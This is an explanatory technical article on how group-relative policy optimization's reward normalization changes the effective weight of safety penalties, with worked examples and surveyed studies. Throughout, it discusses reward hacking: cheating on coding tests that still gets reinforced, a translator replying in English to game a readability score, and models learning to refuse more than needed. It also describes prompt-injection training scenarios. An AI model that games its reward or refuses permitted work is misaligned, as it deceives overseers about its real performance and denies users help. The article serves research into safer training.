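# How auxiliary safety rewards go wrong under group-relative policy optimization

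## GRPO and the safety terms added to it

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule or a second model assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each against the others. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024 for mathematics problems and later used it to train the reasoning model R1. It is now commonly used for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding.

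Developers usually want more from a model than correct answers, so they add auxiliary safety rewards to the task reward. One term subtracts points when a monitor catches the model cheating on a coding test. Another adds a bonus for ignoring a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction planted in a web page or document that the model reads. A third scores whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual way to combine several rewards, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes, is to add them and run GRPO on the total. GRPO then converts the total into a relative score, which can change what the model learns from the safety term.

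### One training step

For each prompt in a batch, the model samples K responses, which form a group. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, used K = 64. A scorer gives response i a reward rᵢ. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s, where s = √( Σ(rᵢ − m)² / (K − 1) )

The result, Aᵢ, is the response's advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. All the figures below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1. Some authors divide by K instead, which only makes every advantage in a group of eight about 7% larger.

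Suppose a group contains four responses to a coding task with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. One response passes honestly, two fail honestly, and one passes by cheating. Without a safety term, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the advantages are +0.87, −0.87, −0.87, +0.87, so training reinforces the cheat as much as the honest solution. If a monitor catches the cheat and subtracts 2, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, −1 and the advantages become +1.22, 0, 0, −1.22, so training now discourages the cheat. The advantages of the two honest failures also rise from −0.87 to 0, even though their rewards are unchanged.

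Every token (a word or word fragment) in a response receives that response's advantage. If a response contains a page of sound reasoning and then an unsafe action in its last line, both receive the same advantage. Shao and colleagues also tried a version that scores each reasoning step, but the standard form gives each response a single score.

The update then works token by token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled the response. In the original version, training maximizes the following quantity, averaged within each response and then across the group:

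min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, so one lucky batch cannot move the model far. With a negative advantage, the same is true of lowering the probability by more than 20%. The last term, D, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy. If q is the reference copy's probability for the token divided by the current model's, then D = q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

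Many current runs use neither safeguard. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, lists a default of β = 0, whereas Shao and colleagues used 0.04. The implementation also makes only one update per batch of samples by default, so ρ equals 1 and the clip never takes effect. Whatever the settings, the reward enters the objective only through A, so a safety term can influence the model only to the extent that it changes the advantages.

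### Why GRPO has no critic

GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm developers typically used to train language models on human preferences. PPO needs advantages too, but it takes its baseline from a critic, a separate network that learns to predict how much reward is still to come at each token. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a PPO pipeline for this training holds four models in memory at once: the model in training, the reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

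Shao and colleagues replaced the critic with the average reward of the group for two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds to the memory and computation needed. It is also hard to train, because the reward normally arrives only at the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every token. The group average takes almost no extra computation once the responses exist. They added that scoring each response relative to its group matches how reward models are mostly trained, on comparisons between answers to the same question.

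GRPO's learning rule is not clearly better than PPO's. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one parameter at its common default, but nearly matched it once the researchers tuned that parameter. Without a critic, GRPO has no estimate of how good a response is on its own and can only compare it with the other K − 1 responses.

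### What the conversion throws away

The advantages in a group sum to zero, because the deviations rᵢ − m add up to Km − Km = 0 and dividing them all by s doesn't change that. So training cannot discourage every response in a group. If all eight responses cheat and a graded penalty is larger for some than for others, training reinforces the mildest cheats. The honest failures in the coding example gained advantage for the same reason, since lowering the cheat's advantage had to raise the advantage of other responses.

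Adding a constant c to every reward in a group does not change the advantages, because the mean also rises by c, leaving s and each reward's deviation from the mean unchanged. A safety bonus that all K responses earn therefore has no effect on the update. For the same reason, a penalty of 1 for unsafe responses has the same effect as a bonus of 1 for safe ones, as long as every response counts as one or the other.

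Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive constant a also leaves the update unchanged, because each deviation and s are both multiplied by a, which cancels. For example, giving 10 points for a pass instead of 1 has no effect if everything else in the sum is also multiplied by ten. When several rewards are summed, dividing by s also changes the weight of each one.

Many safety scores take only two values, caught or not caught, and there the advantages have a closed form. Suppose k of the K responses get the high reward and the rest get a reward lower by d. The mean lies d(K − k)/K below the high reward and dk/K above the low one. The squared deviations add up to

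k · d²(K − k)²/K² + (K − k) · d²k²/K² = d²k(K − k)/K

so s = d√( k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)) ). Dividing the deviations by s gives

high-reward responses: +√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) )

low-reward responses: −√( (K − 1)k / (K(K − k)) )

For K = 8 and k = 1, the single high-reward response gets an advantage of +2.475 and each of the other seven gets −0.354. For k = 7, each of the seven high-reward responses gets +0.354 and the single low-reward response gets −2.475. These values depend only on the counts because the gap d cancels. When a group has only two reward values, doubling the penalty for one cheating response in eight therefore leaves its advantage at −2.475, which is one limit on what larger penalties can do.

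### Dropping or moving the standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that removes the division by s, leaving the mean-only advantage rᵢ − m. It also removes the division by response length that comes from averaging within each response.

Their case against s starts from the theory of policy gradients. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. The group mean does depend on the response, since rᵢ is part of it, but the dependence is harmless. Writing m₋ᵢ for the mean of the other K − 1 rewards,

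rᵢ − m = ((K − 1)/K) · (rᵢ − m₋ᵢ)

so the mean-only advantage is a comparison with the other responses, shrunk by a fixed factor. Dividing by s has no such excuse, because s differs from prompt to prompt. Prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail have a small s, and the division gives them extra weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. For a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0:

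| High-reward responses (k) | GRPO advantage, high / low | Mean-only advantage, high / low | Factor 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.475 / −0.354 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 2.83 |
| 2 | +1.620 / −0.540 | +0.750 / −0.250 | 2.16 |
| 4 | +0.935 / −0.935 | +0.500 / −0.500 | 1.87 |
| 7 | +0.354 / −2.475 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 2.83 |

Compared with the mean-only version, a group with a single success or a single failure therefore gains about 50% more weight than an evenly split one. This is an unintended side effect of the arithmetic, though it may be welcome for a safety term, since a rare violation is often the one that matters most.

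Dividing by length makes the model drift towards long wrong answers, because a failing response of 1,000 tokens gets a fifth of the discouragement per token that a failing response of 200 tokens gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and found that Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a long response caught cheating would be treated just as leniently, but they did not measure this because their only reward was correctness.

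Removing s makes the size of the update depend directly on the raw scale of the rewards, a drawback noted in Hugging Face's documentation. Adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't change the mean-only advantages, but multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the advantages by ten.

As a compromise, batch-level normalization keeps the group mean as the baseline but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. Suppose a batch holds two groups of four, and a learned safety scorer gives the first group 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52 and the second 0, 1, 0, 1. Group-level normalization produces advantages of ±0.87 in both groups, so a difference of 0.02 counts as much as the difference between the worst score and the best. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead gives about ±0.03 in the first group and ±1.32 in the second.

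*REINFORCE++* (2025) defends a closely related method, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch, arguing that the bias fades because the batch's mean and standard deviation approach constants as the batch grows. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared the two standard deviations on base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that the batch-level one gave clearly better reasoning accuracy. It attributes the improvement to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. That comparison, too, is about the accuracy of answers, so it provides little evidence of how a safety term would fare.

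### Safety terms in use

An early attempt to put safety into GRPO took the simplest route. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a scorer to rate responses from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They added the four scores with equal weights and normalized the sum within groups of four, with no KL penalty. The prompts were 7,000 attempts to provoke harmful output, 1,000 of which they held back for evaluation. (The paper calls the reward a sum in one place and an average in another. Since a factor of four cancels in the division by s, the two give identical advantages.)

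Safety scores rose at every model size, from 0.42 to 0.70 at 0.5 billion parameters, from 0.62 to 0.82 at 7 billion and from 0.67 to 0.85 at 14 billion. Meaningfulness rose by only 0.03 or 0.04. The same scorer had supplied the training reward, so the gains mainly show that the model learned to score well on it. More reassuringly, three annotators in a small blind test compared 100 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and preferred the trained version in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

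So a fixed-weight sum can work, at least on prompts chosen so that safety is always at stake. The experiment doesn't show whether the equal weights mattered, since Li and colleagues never varied them and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". They planned to raise the weight on safety and train further if the model failed a final check on sensitive prompts, but it passed.

They trained the smallest model against a single score that predicted the combined rating directly. Safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused somewhat more often than necessary. They concluded that separate scores keep the objectives in balance, but it is unclear why they would. GRPO receives one number per response either way, so a polite refusal and a useful but unsafe answer with equal totals get equal advantages. The difference more likely came from the scorers' errors or from chance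 variation between the two runs.

Li and colleagues also noted that dividing by s could inflate tiny differences in score. They thought this was probably harmless, since the responses would then be about equally good, and reported that it seldom happened because quality usually varied within a group. Their argument holds if the tiny differences are random, because their effects then cancel over many batches. But if the scorer consistently rates longer refusals slightly higher, for example, the division would magnify that bias at every step.

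For R1, DeepSeek instead took its safety reward from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This model rated each response individually, including the reasoning before the answer. A separate model rated the helpfulness of the final summary only. Each general query belonged to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and its responses received only the matching reward. The training data included 12,000 questions on harmlessness and 66,000 on helpfulness.

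Each of the 16 responses in a group for a safety question was scored on the sum of a safety reward, a reward for correct format and a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. Because the sum included no helpfulness reward, a flat refusal may score as well as a careful reply that is equally safe, though *DeepSeek-R1* does not measure this effect. DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, having found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

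### How a safety term misbehaves

A safety term can be too weak. If the penalty for the caught cheat in the coding example is reduced from 2 to 0.5, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the cheat's advantage is +0.26. Training still makes the cheat more likely, even though the monitor caught it and the penalty was applied, because a penalized pass earns more reward than an honest failure.

A safety reward can also be so strong that the model gives up useful behaviour to get it. Unnecessary refusal is the familiar example. The extra refusals in Li and colleagues' single-score run are a mild case.

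When all K responses get the same safety score, the safety term adds a constant to the group's rewards and has no effect on the update, whether the responses were all safe or all dangerous. A designer who watches only the average safety score may miss this and assume that the term is still training the model.

Finally, a term can reward something other than what its designer meant. The scorer may be at fault. Li and colleagues point out that if annotators rate every refusal as polite and safe, the model may learn to refuse too often. But this can also happen when the scorer is accurate. In the coding example, the penalty of 2 was applied only to the response it was meant for, yet it removed all the pressure against failing the task.

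## How a shared denominator changes the weight of a safety term

In summed normalization, GRPO adds the task and safety rewards and divides both by the standard deviation of their total within the group. That standard deviation differs from group to group, so a safety term with a fixed weight can dominate the update on one prompt and hardly matter on the next.

### The effective weight

Write t for a response's task reward, v for its safety reward and w for the designer's weight on safety, so that the total is t + w·v. The total's deviation from its group mean is the task reward's deviation plus w times the safety reward's deviation. Let s_t, s_v and s be the standard deviations of the task reward, the safety reward and the total. Let z_t and z_v stand for the two rewards after separate normalization, so that each deviation equals a standard deviation times a z. Dividing by s then gives

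A = (s_t / s) · z_t + (w · s_v / s) · z_v

The factor in front of z_v is the effective weight of the safety term. It equals the designer's weight, w, times the standard deviation of the safety reward, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for any number of rewards. The designer controls only w, since the two standard deviations depend on the responses the model happened to sample.

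A reward that varies more gets more effective weight. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, rewarding accuracy plus readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by replying in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability.

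A scorer with a wide range dominates because the rewards are added together, so dropping the division would not fix this. The ratio of the two effective weights is w·s_v / s_t, which doesn't contain s. With mean-only advantages, the same Llama model still gained readability (0.77) and lost accuracy (0.63), though less than with the division. The division causes a different problem, which appears when two prompts are compared.

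### The same penalty on two prompts

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a monitor subtracts 0.1 for a violation. The model samples eight responses to each of two prompts. All eight are correct on the first prompt, and only four are correct on the second. In each group, one of the correct responses contains a violation.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Mean-only advantage |
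|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight correct | Violator | 0.9 | −2.475 | −0.0875 |
| | Seven others | 1 | +0.354 | +0.0125 |
| Four correct | Violator | 0.9 | +0.79 | +0.4125 |
| | Three other correct answers | 1 | +0.98 | +0.5125 |
| | Four wrong answers | 0 | −0.93 | −0.4875 |

The safety reward has a standard deviation of 0.354 in both groups, so w·s_v is 0.0354 in both. On the first prompt, only the violation varies, so s is also 0.0354 and the effective weight is 1. On the second prompt, s is 0.522, nearly all of it from differences in correctness, so the same penalty for the same violation has an effective weight of 0.068, about one-fifteenth of its weight on the first prompt.

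The violator's advantage on the second prompt is positive even when only the mean is subtracted, so normalization is not the cause. Dividing a whole group by one positive number cannot change the sign of an advantage or the order of the responses. As with the penalty of 0.5 in the coding example, the penalty for a violation is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, here only a tenth of it. A designer who dislikes this outcome has to change the size of the penalty relative to that reward.

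Dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the safety term's weight between prompts. When advantages only subtract the group mean, the violator trails a clean correct answer by 0.1 on both prompts. With the division, it trails by 2.83 on the easy first prompt and by 0.19 on the harder second one, where a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.92. Avoiding a violation on the easy prompt therefore counts about one and a half times as much as answering the harder one correctly, although the designer intended it to count a tenth as much.

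Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, argue that summing rewards before normalizing follows the designer's weights if those weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards. This is true within a group, but across groups each contribution is also divided by its own group's s, so the weights hold only between groups whose total rewards vary equally.

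A single prompt can produce both groups with only correct answers and groups with some wrong ones. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only correct answers. A lone violation in such a group has an effective weight of 1. If one of the other seven answers is wrong, the effective weight drops to about 0.1.

### Small terms at full strength

The clearest experiment on this effect used a stand-in for a safety term, a small bonus for predicting the next observation. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) added this bonus while training language models on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Early in training, many groups contained only failed attempts, so the task reward was constant within them. The bonus then supplied most of the variation in reward, and its coefficient cancelled because it appeared in both the numerator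 and the denominator of the advantage.

Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between about ±7 and ±9, with no trend across this tenfold range. Advantages this large were possible because the implementation pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.475 for eight values and about 14 for 200. The models learned to predict almost perfectly but stopped completing chores, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of a model trained without the bonus.

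The cancellation holds only while the auxiliary term accounts for most of the reward variation in the group. The same pool contained a penalty for invalid actions, and if that penalty had varied more than the bonus, it would have largely determined the advantages.

Girgis and colleagues tested a penalty that is closer to a safety term, though in a toy environment with a small network instead of a language model. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal worth 1 and receives a penalty for stepping on lava, which covers a fifth of the tiles. Under summed normalization, a penalty weight of just 0.01 cut lava visits almost to their minimum. Under separate normalization, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

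They read the gradual response as more faithful to the weights. This is debatable because the reward does not penalize detours, so an agent that can walk around the lava should do so for any penalty above zero. The lower rate of reaching the goal is better evidence that the tiny penalty had too much influence.

The shared denominator can also weaken the task signal. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to design analog circuits, gives invalid designs a constant penalty. In groups that mix valid and invalid designs, this penalty can account for most of the variance and compress the differences among the valid ones. In the second group above, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10 would shrink the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1.92 to 0.30, so the model would learn much less about the task from that group.

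### When the rewards pull against each other

The denominator also depends on how the rewards move together. The variance of a sum of two rewards is

s² = s_t² + w²·s_v² + 2w·Cov(t, v)

where the covariance, Cov(t, v), is positive if responses that score well on one reward tend to score well on the other, and negative if they tend to score badly. With more rewards, s² is the sum of every entry in the covariance matrix: each weighted reward's variance, plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use this identity as the starting point for a method that changes the denominator.

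On the second prompt above, the three parts are 0.2857, 0.00125 and −0.0143, which add up to 0.2727, the square of 0.522. The covariance is negative because the only violator is also correct, but it makes little difference because the penalty is so small.

The covariance makes a large difference when two rewards of similar size conflict. Hu and colleagues train agents with a utility reward for completing the user's task during a prompt-injection attack and a security reward for not carrying out the attacker's instruction. Suppose two of four responses complete the task but obey the injection, while the other two refuse to do anything. If utility has a weight of 1 and security 0.9, the totals are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The variances of the two weighted rewards add up to 0.603, but the covariance term subtracts 0.600, so s, the standard deviation of the totals, is only 0.058.

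Dividing by such a small number multiplies the deviations by 17. The two agents that obeyed the injection get advantages of +0.87 each and the two that refused get −0.87, compared with ±0.05 for mean-only advantages. With a security weight of 1.1, the signs reverse and training pushes just as hard towards refusing everything. With a weight of exactly 1, the totals tie and the group provides no training signal. Training can therefore push strongly towards one of two bad outcomes even when the designer is nearly indifferent between them.

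If instead two responses achieved both goals and two achieved neither, the totals would be 1.9, 1.9, 0 and 0. The advantages would again be ±0.87, although the difference in reward is 19 times larger.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this kind of cancellation can turn noise into large advantages. In the injection example, a scoring error of slightly more than 0.1 could decide which behaviour training reinforces. Hu and colleagues view the changing denominator more favourably, as a useful way to adapt the size of the update to the relationship between the rewards, and point out that it leaves the relative weights inside a group intact. They object, however, that the reward with the largest scale controls the adjustment. In their three-reward example, one reward supplies 91% of the covariance sum.

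### Do different rewards collapse into the same advantage?

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, and motivated it with a different argument against normalizing the sum. They consider a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The two totals might be (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), and GRPO turns all three pairs into advantages of −0.707 and +0.707. They argue that (0, 2) should give a stronger training signal than (0, 1), because the better response met two goals instead of one.

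In a group of two, the standard deviation is the difference between the totals divided by √2, so any difference produces advantages of ±0.707. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the division then keeps only the sign of the difference. Larger groups also keep the relative sizes of the differences within the group. Totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2 become −0.78, −0.78, +0.26 and +1.31, so meeting two goals gives five times the advantage of meeting one. Scale is still lost between groups, so totals of 0, 0, 0, 1 and of 0, 0, 0, 2 produce identical advantages.

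Responses in a group with equal total rewards get equal advantages, even if their individual rewards differ. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning, proves this for continuous scores. Adding the rewards discards these differences, so advantages that only subtract the group mean lose them too. A designer who chooses the weights also chooses which responses tie.

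The premise that meeting two goals should always produce a stronger update than meeting one is also open to question. It makes sense if the designer intends a total reward of 2 to count twice as much as a total of 1. But in that case it is enough to stop dividing by the standard deviation, since rewards of (0, 2) then give advantages of ±1 and rewards of (0, 1) give ±0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that in larger groups the change adds only a few distinct advantage values. The number of distinct values is a poor measure of quality, though, because adding random noise to every reward would make them all distinct.

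The two goals may also overlap. In the tool-calling tasks of Olaleye and colleagues, a response can earn the format, length and structure rewards only if its accuracy score is positive, so one success often earns several rewards, and a higher total partly reflects counting the same success more than once. When they normalized each reward across the batch, covariances between rewards accounted for 49% of the variance of the weighted sum with three rewards and 57% with four.

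For a safety term, the pair (1, 2) may be the most useful of the three. If both answers are correct and only one is safe, the comparison isolates the violation. In a (0, 2) pair, the better response is both correct and safe, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of safety from that of correctness. A designer might reasonably want the (1, 2) pair to carry at least as much weight as the (0, 2) pair, but the premise would give it half as much.

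### What the division is for

Dividing by the standard deviation puts rewards from different prompts on a common scale. This helps when a learned scorer's ratings vary more on one prompt than on another for reasons unrelated to how important the prompts are.

Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves learning on prompts where responses rarely differ in reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. Using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the learning signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version that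 only subtracts the mean stalled.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason to divide by the standard deviation. For a single right-or-wrong reward, they prove that the objective curves less on prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps there. The division provides those larger steps. Their convergence guarantee is better with the division than without it if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In tests on mathematics problems, the division beat both the undivided version and batch-level normalization at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion.

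Their main proof assumes that learning on one prompt does not affect the others. If that held for a safety term, the fifteenfold difference would mostly change how quickly the model learned each prompt. But a habit such as cheating can carry over between prompts, so their relative weights also affect what the model ends up doing.

The boost to small terms can also be useful. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format, compared with none without it. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training. The division may also have helped by raising the format reward to full strength when all four responses in a group tied on correctness, as it did the penalty of 0.1 on the first prompt.

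For a penalty on cheating, however, the boost tends to come where cheating helps least. When all eight attempts solve an easy problem and only one cheats, cheating earns that attempt nothing extra, and its advantage is −2.475. When seven honest attempts fail a hard problem and only the one that cheats passes, it earns a reward of 0.9 against 0 for the others, and its advantage is +2.475, the same as it would be with no penalty.

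## Normalizing each reward separately

The most direct fix for a shared denominator is to standardize each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards together. A reward with a wide range then no longer dominates one with a narrow range.

### MO-GRPO and GDPO

Ichihara and colleagues proposed MO-GRPO to stop models from optimizing one reward at the expense of another, as their translator did with readability. For each reward, MO-GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by that reward's own standard deviation in the group, then adds the results. With two uncorrelated rewards and large groups, each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage whatever its range, compared with 0.20 and 0.98 in the earlier example. The MO-GRPO-trained translator wrote Japanese when given the sentence that the GRPO-trained one had rendered in simple English. The Japanese output scored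 0.69 for accuracy and 0.40 for readability, compared with 0.57 and 0.99 for the English one.

MO-GRPO was also tested on a simulated two-joint arm trained to approach four targets, with one reward per target. Over five runs, MO-GRPO averaged a total reward of 1.48 per step, GRPO 1.29 and the mean-only version 1.10, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.26. In a simpler test, a small network chose among 50 options and received three noisy rewards. MO-GRPO learned faster there too, but all three rewards favoured the same option and differed mainly in noise. The test therefore shows that equal scaling stops a noisy reward from dominating, but it provides little evidence about rewards that conflict.

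The division removes each reward's scale, so multiplying a penalty by ten has no effect on MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues consider this convenient because developers can use scorers without rescaling them. But it also means developers can't make safety matter more or less in the usual way, by scaling its penalty.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, restores that control by applying the weights after normalization. If zₖ is reward k after separate normalization and wₖ its weight, GDPO first computes

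S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

for each response. It then subtracts the mean of S over the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation of S over the batch. Each z already sums to zero within its group, so the batch mean is zero and this last step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It keeps the updates from growing as a designer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

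Unlike the division in GRPO, separate normalization can change which response gets the highest advantage. Ichihara and colleagues give an example in which three responses score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. Normalizing the summed rewards gives advantages of −1.03, +0.06 and +0.97. Normalizing each reward separately gives −0.24, +0.38 and −0.13, so the second response ranks highest and training discourages the third. A spread of 0.10 on the second reward now counts as much as a spread of 0.80 on the first. This helps if the second reward is a safety score that happens to use a narrow range, but it is a mistake if the spread of 0.10 is noise.

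### The two prompts again

In the earlier example, a correct answer added 1 to the reward, a violation subtracted 0.1, and one correct response in each group of eight contained a violation. All eight responses were correct on the first prompt and four were correct on the second. Under separate normalization, the violating response has a safety value of −2.475 in both groups, so with a weight of 0.1 the violation contributes −0.2475 to that response's advantage before the batch step. The last column assumes that the batch holds only these two groups, which makes the batch standard deviation 0.664.

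| Prompt | Response | Summed | Separate, before batch step | Separate, after batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight correct | Violator | −2.475 | −0.2475 | −0.37 |
| | Seven others | +0.354 | +0.035 | +0.05 |
| Four correct | Violator | +0.79 | +0.69 | +1.04 |
| | Three other correct answers | +0.98 | +0.97 | +1.46 |
| | Four wrong answers | −0.93 | −0.90 | −1.36 |

Before the batch step, the violator now trails a clean correct answer by 0.28 on both prompts, instead of by 2.83 on one and 0.19 on the other. However, the violator on the second prompt still has a positive advantage.

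The batch step can bring back part of the original problem. If the model solves every prompt in the batch and one response in each group contains a violation, only the safety reward varies. The batch's standard deviation is then proportional to the safety weight, so the weight cancels and each violating response gets an advantage of −2.65. The weight of 0.1 affects the advantages only if correctness also varies within the batch.

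Separate normalization handles conflicting rewards better. In the prompt-injection example, two of four agents completed the task but obeyed the attacker, and two refused to do anything. With weights of 1 for utility and 0.9 for security, normalizing the summed reward gives advantages of ±0.87. Normalizing each reward separately gives ±0.09 before the batch step, which better reflects the preferences of a designer who is almost indifferent between the two outcomes.

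Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). With equal weights, every total is 1, so GRPO gives advantages of zero. GDPO also gives zero, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so their normalized values are exact opposites and cancel.

### Tests on format, length and bugs

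Liu and colleagues also ran GDPO in their tool-calling test, which rewarded correct calls and correct format. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. They averaged the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, over five runs:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean-only advantages | 29.3% | 0% |
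| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The gap was smaller at 3 billion parameters. Accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct in 82.2% of outputs with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

The mathematics test is closer to a safety problem because the two rewards compete. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, although it usually needed more on hard problems. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps but lost accuracy. The GDPO-trained model then recovered more of its accuracy, while the GRPO-trained model began to deteriorate after 400 steps. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the GDPO-trained model scored 29.4% and exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of its answers, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for the GRPO-trained model.

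The untrained model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO preserved accuracy on AIME without improving it. Two larger models lost accuracy there under both methods, though less under GDPO. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO. On easier benchmarks the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

One coding experiment added a third reward, for programs that run without errors. Programs from the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but on all four benchmarks, fewer of GDPO's programs hit errors when run. On CodeContests, 2.5% did, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

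Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Olaleye and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling, with smaller batches and different rewards. GDPO earned more training reward than GRPO with three or four rewards, but on held-out prompts its accuracy score was slightly lower than GRPO's with two rewards (0.474 against 0.479), higher with three (0.446 against 0.397), and no better with four. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the fourth.

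All of these tests use format, length or bugs as stand-ins for safety. A program can check these almost without error, and breaking the format seldom helps a model solve its task. Cheating, by contrast, often raises the task reward, and monitors for it make mistakes. The closest test of separate normalization on a safety penalty is still Girgis and colleagues' toy grid with lava.

### Rare violations and false alarms

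A lone violator receives the most extreme normalized safety reward possible, −2.475 in a group of eight and −7.875 in a group of 64. This is desirable if the violation is real and serious, but a monitor's false alarm produces the same value. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, about one in thirteen honest groups of eight will contain a single flag. As real violations become rarer, a larger share of these extreme values falls on honest responses.

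As with small scoring errors, random false alarms mostly cancel out over many batches, but consistent ones do not. If the monitor flags every response that mentions the test file, training steadily discourages mentioning it, including in honest reports that a test is broken.

Graded safety scores have the same problem without any flag, since separate normalization also magnifies tiny differences. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that GDPO wasted optimization on their length reward, which varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that earned it. When all four responses in a group earned the format reward, that reward was constant and had no effect, while separate normalization scaled the small differences in the length reward up to full size.

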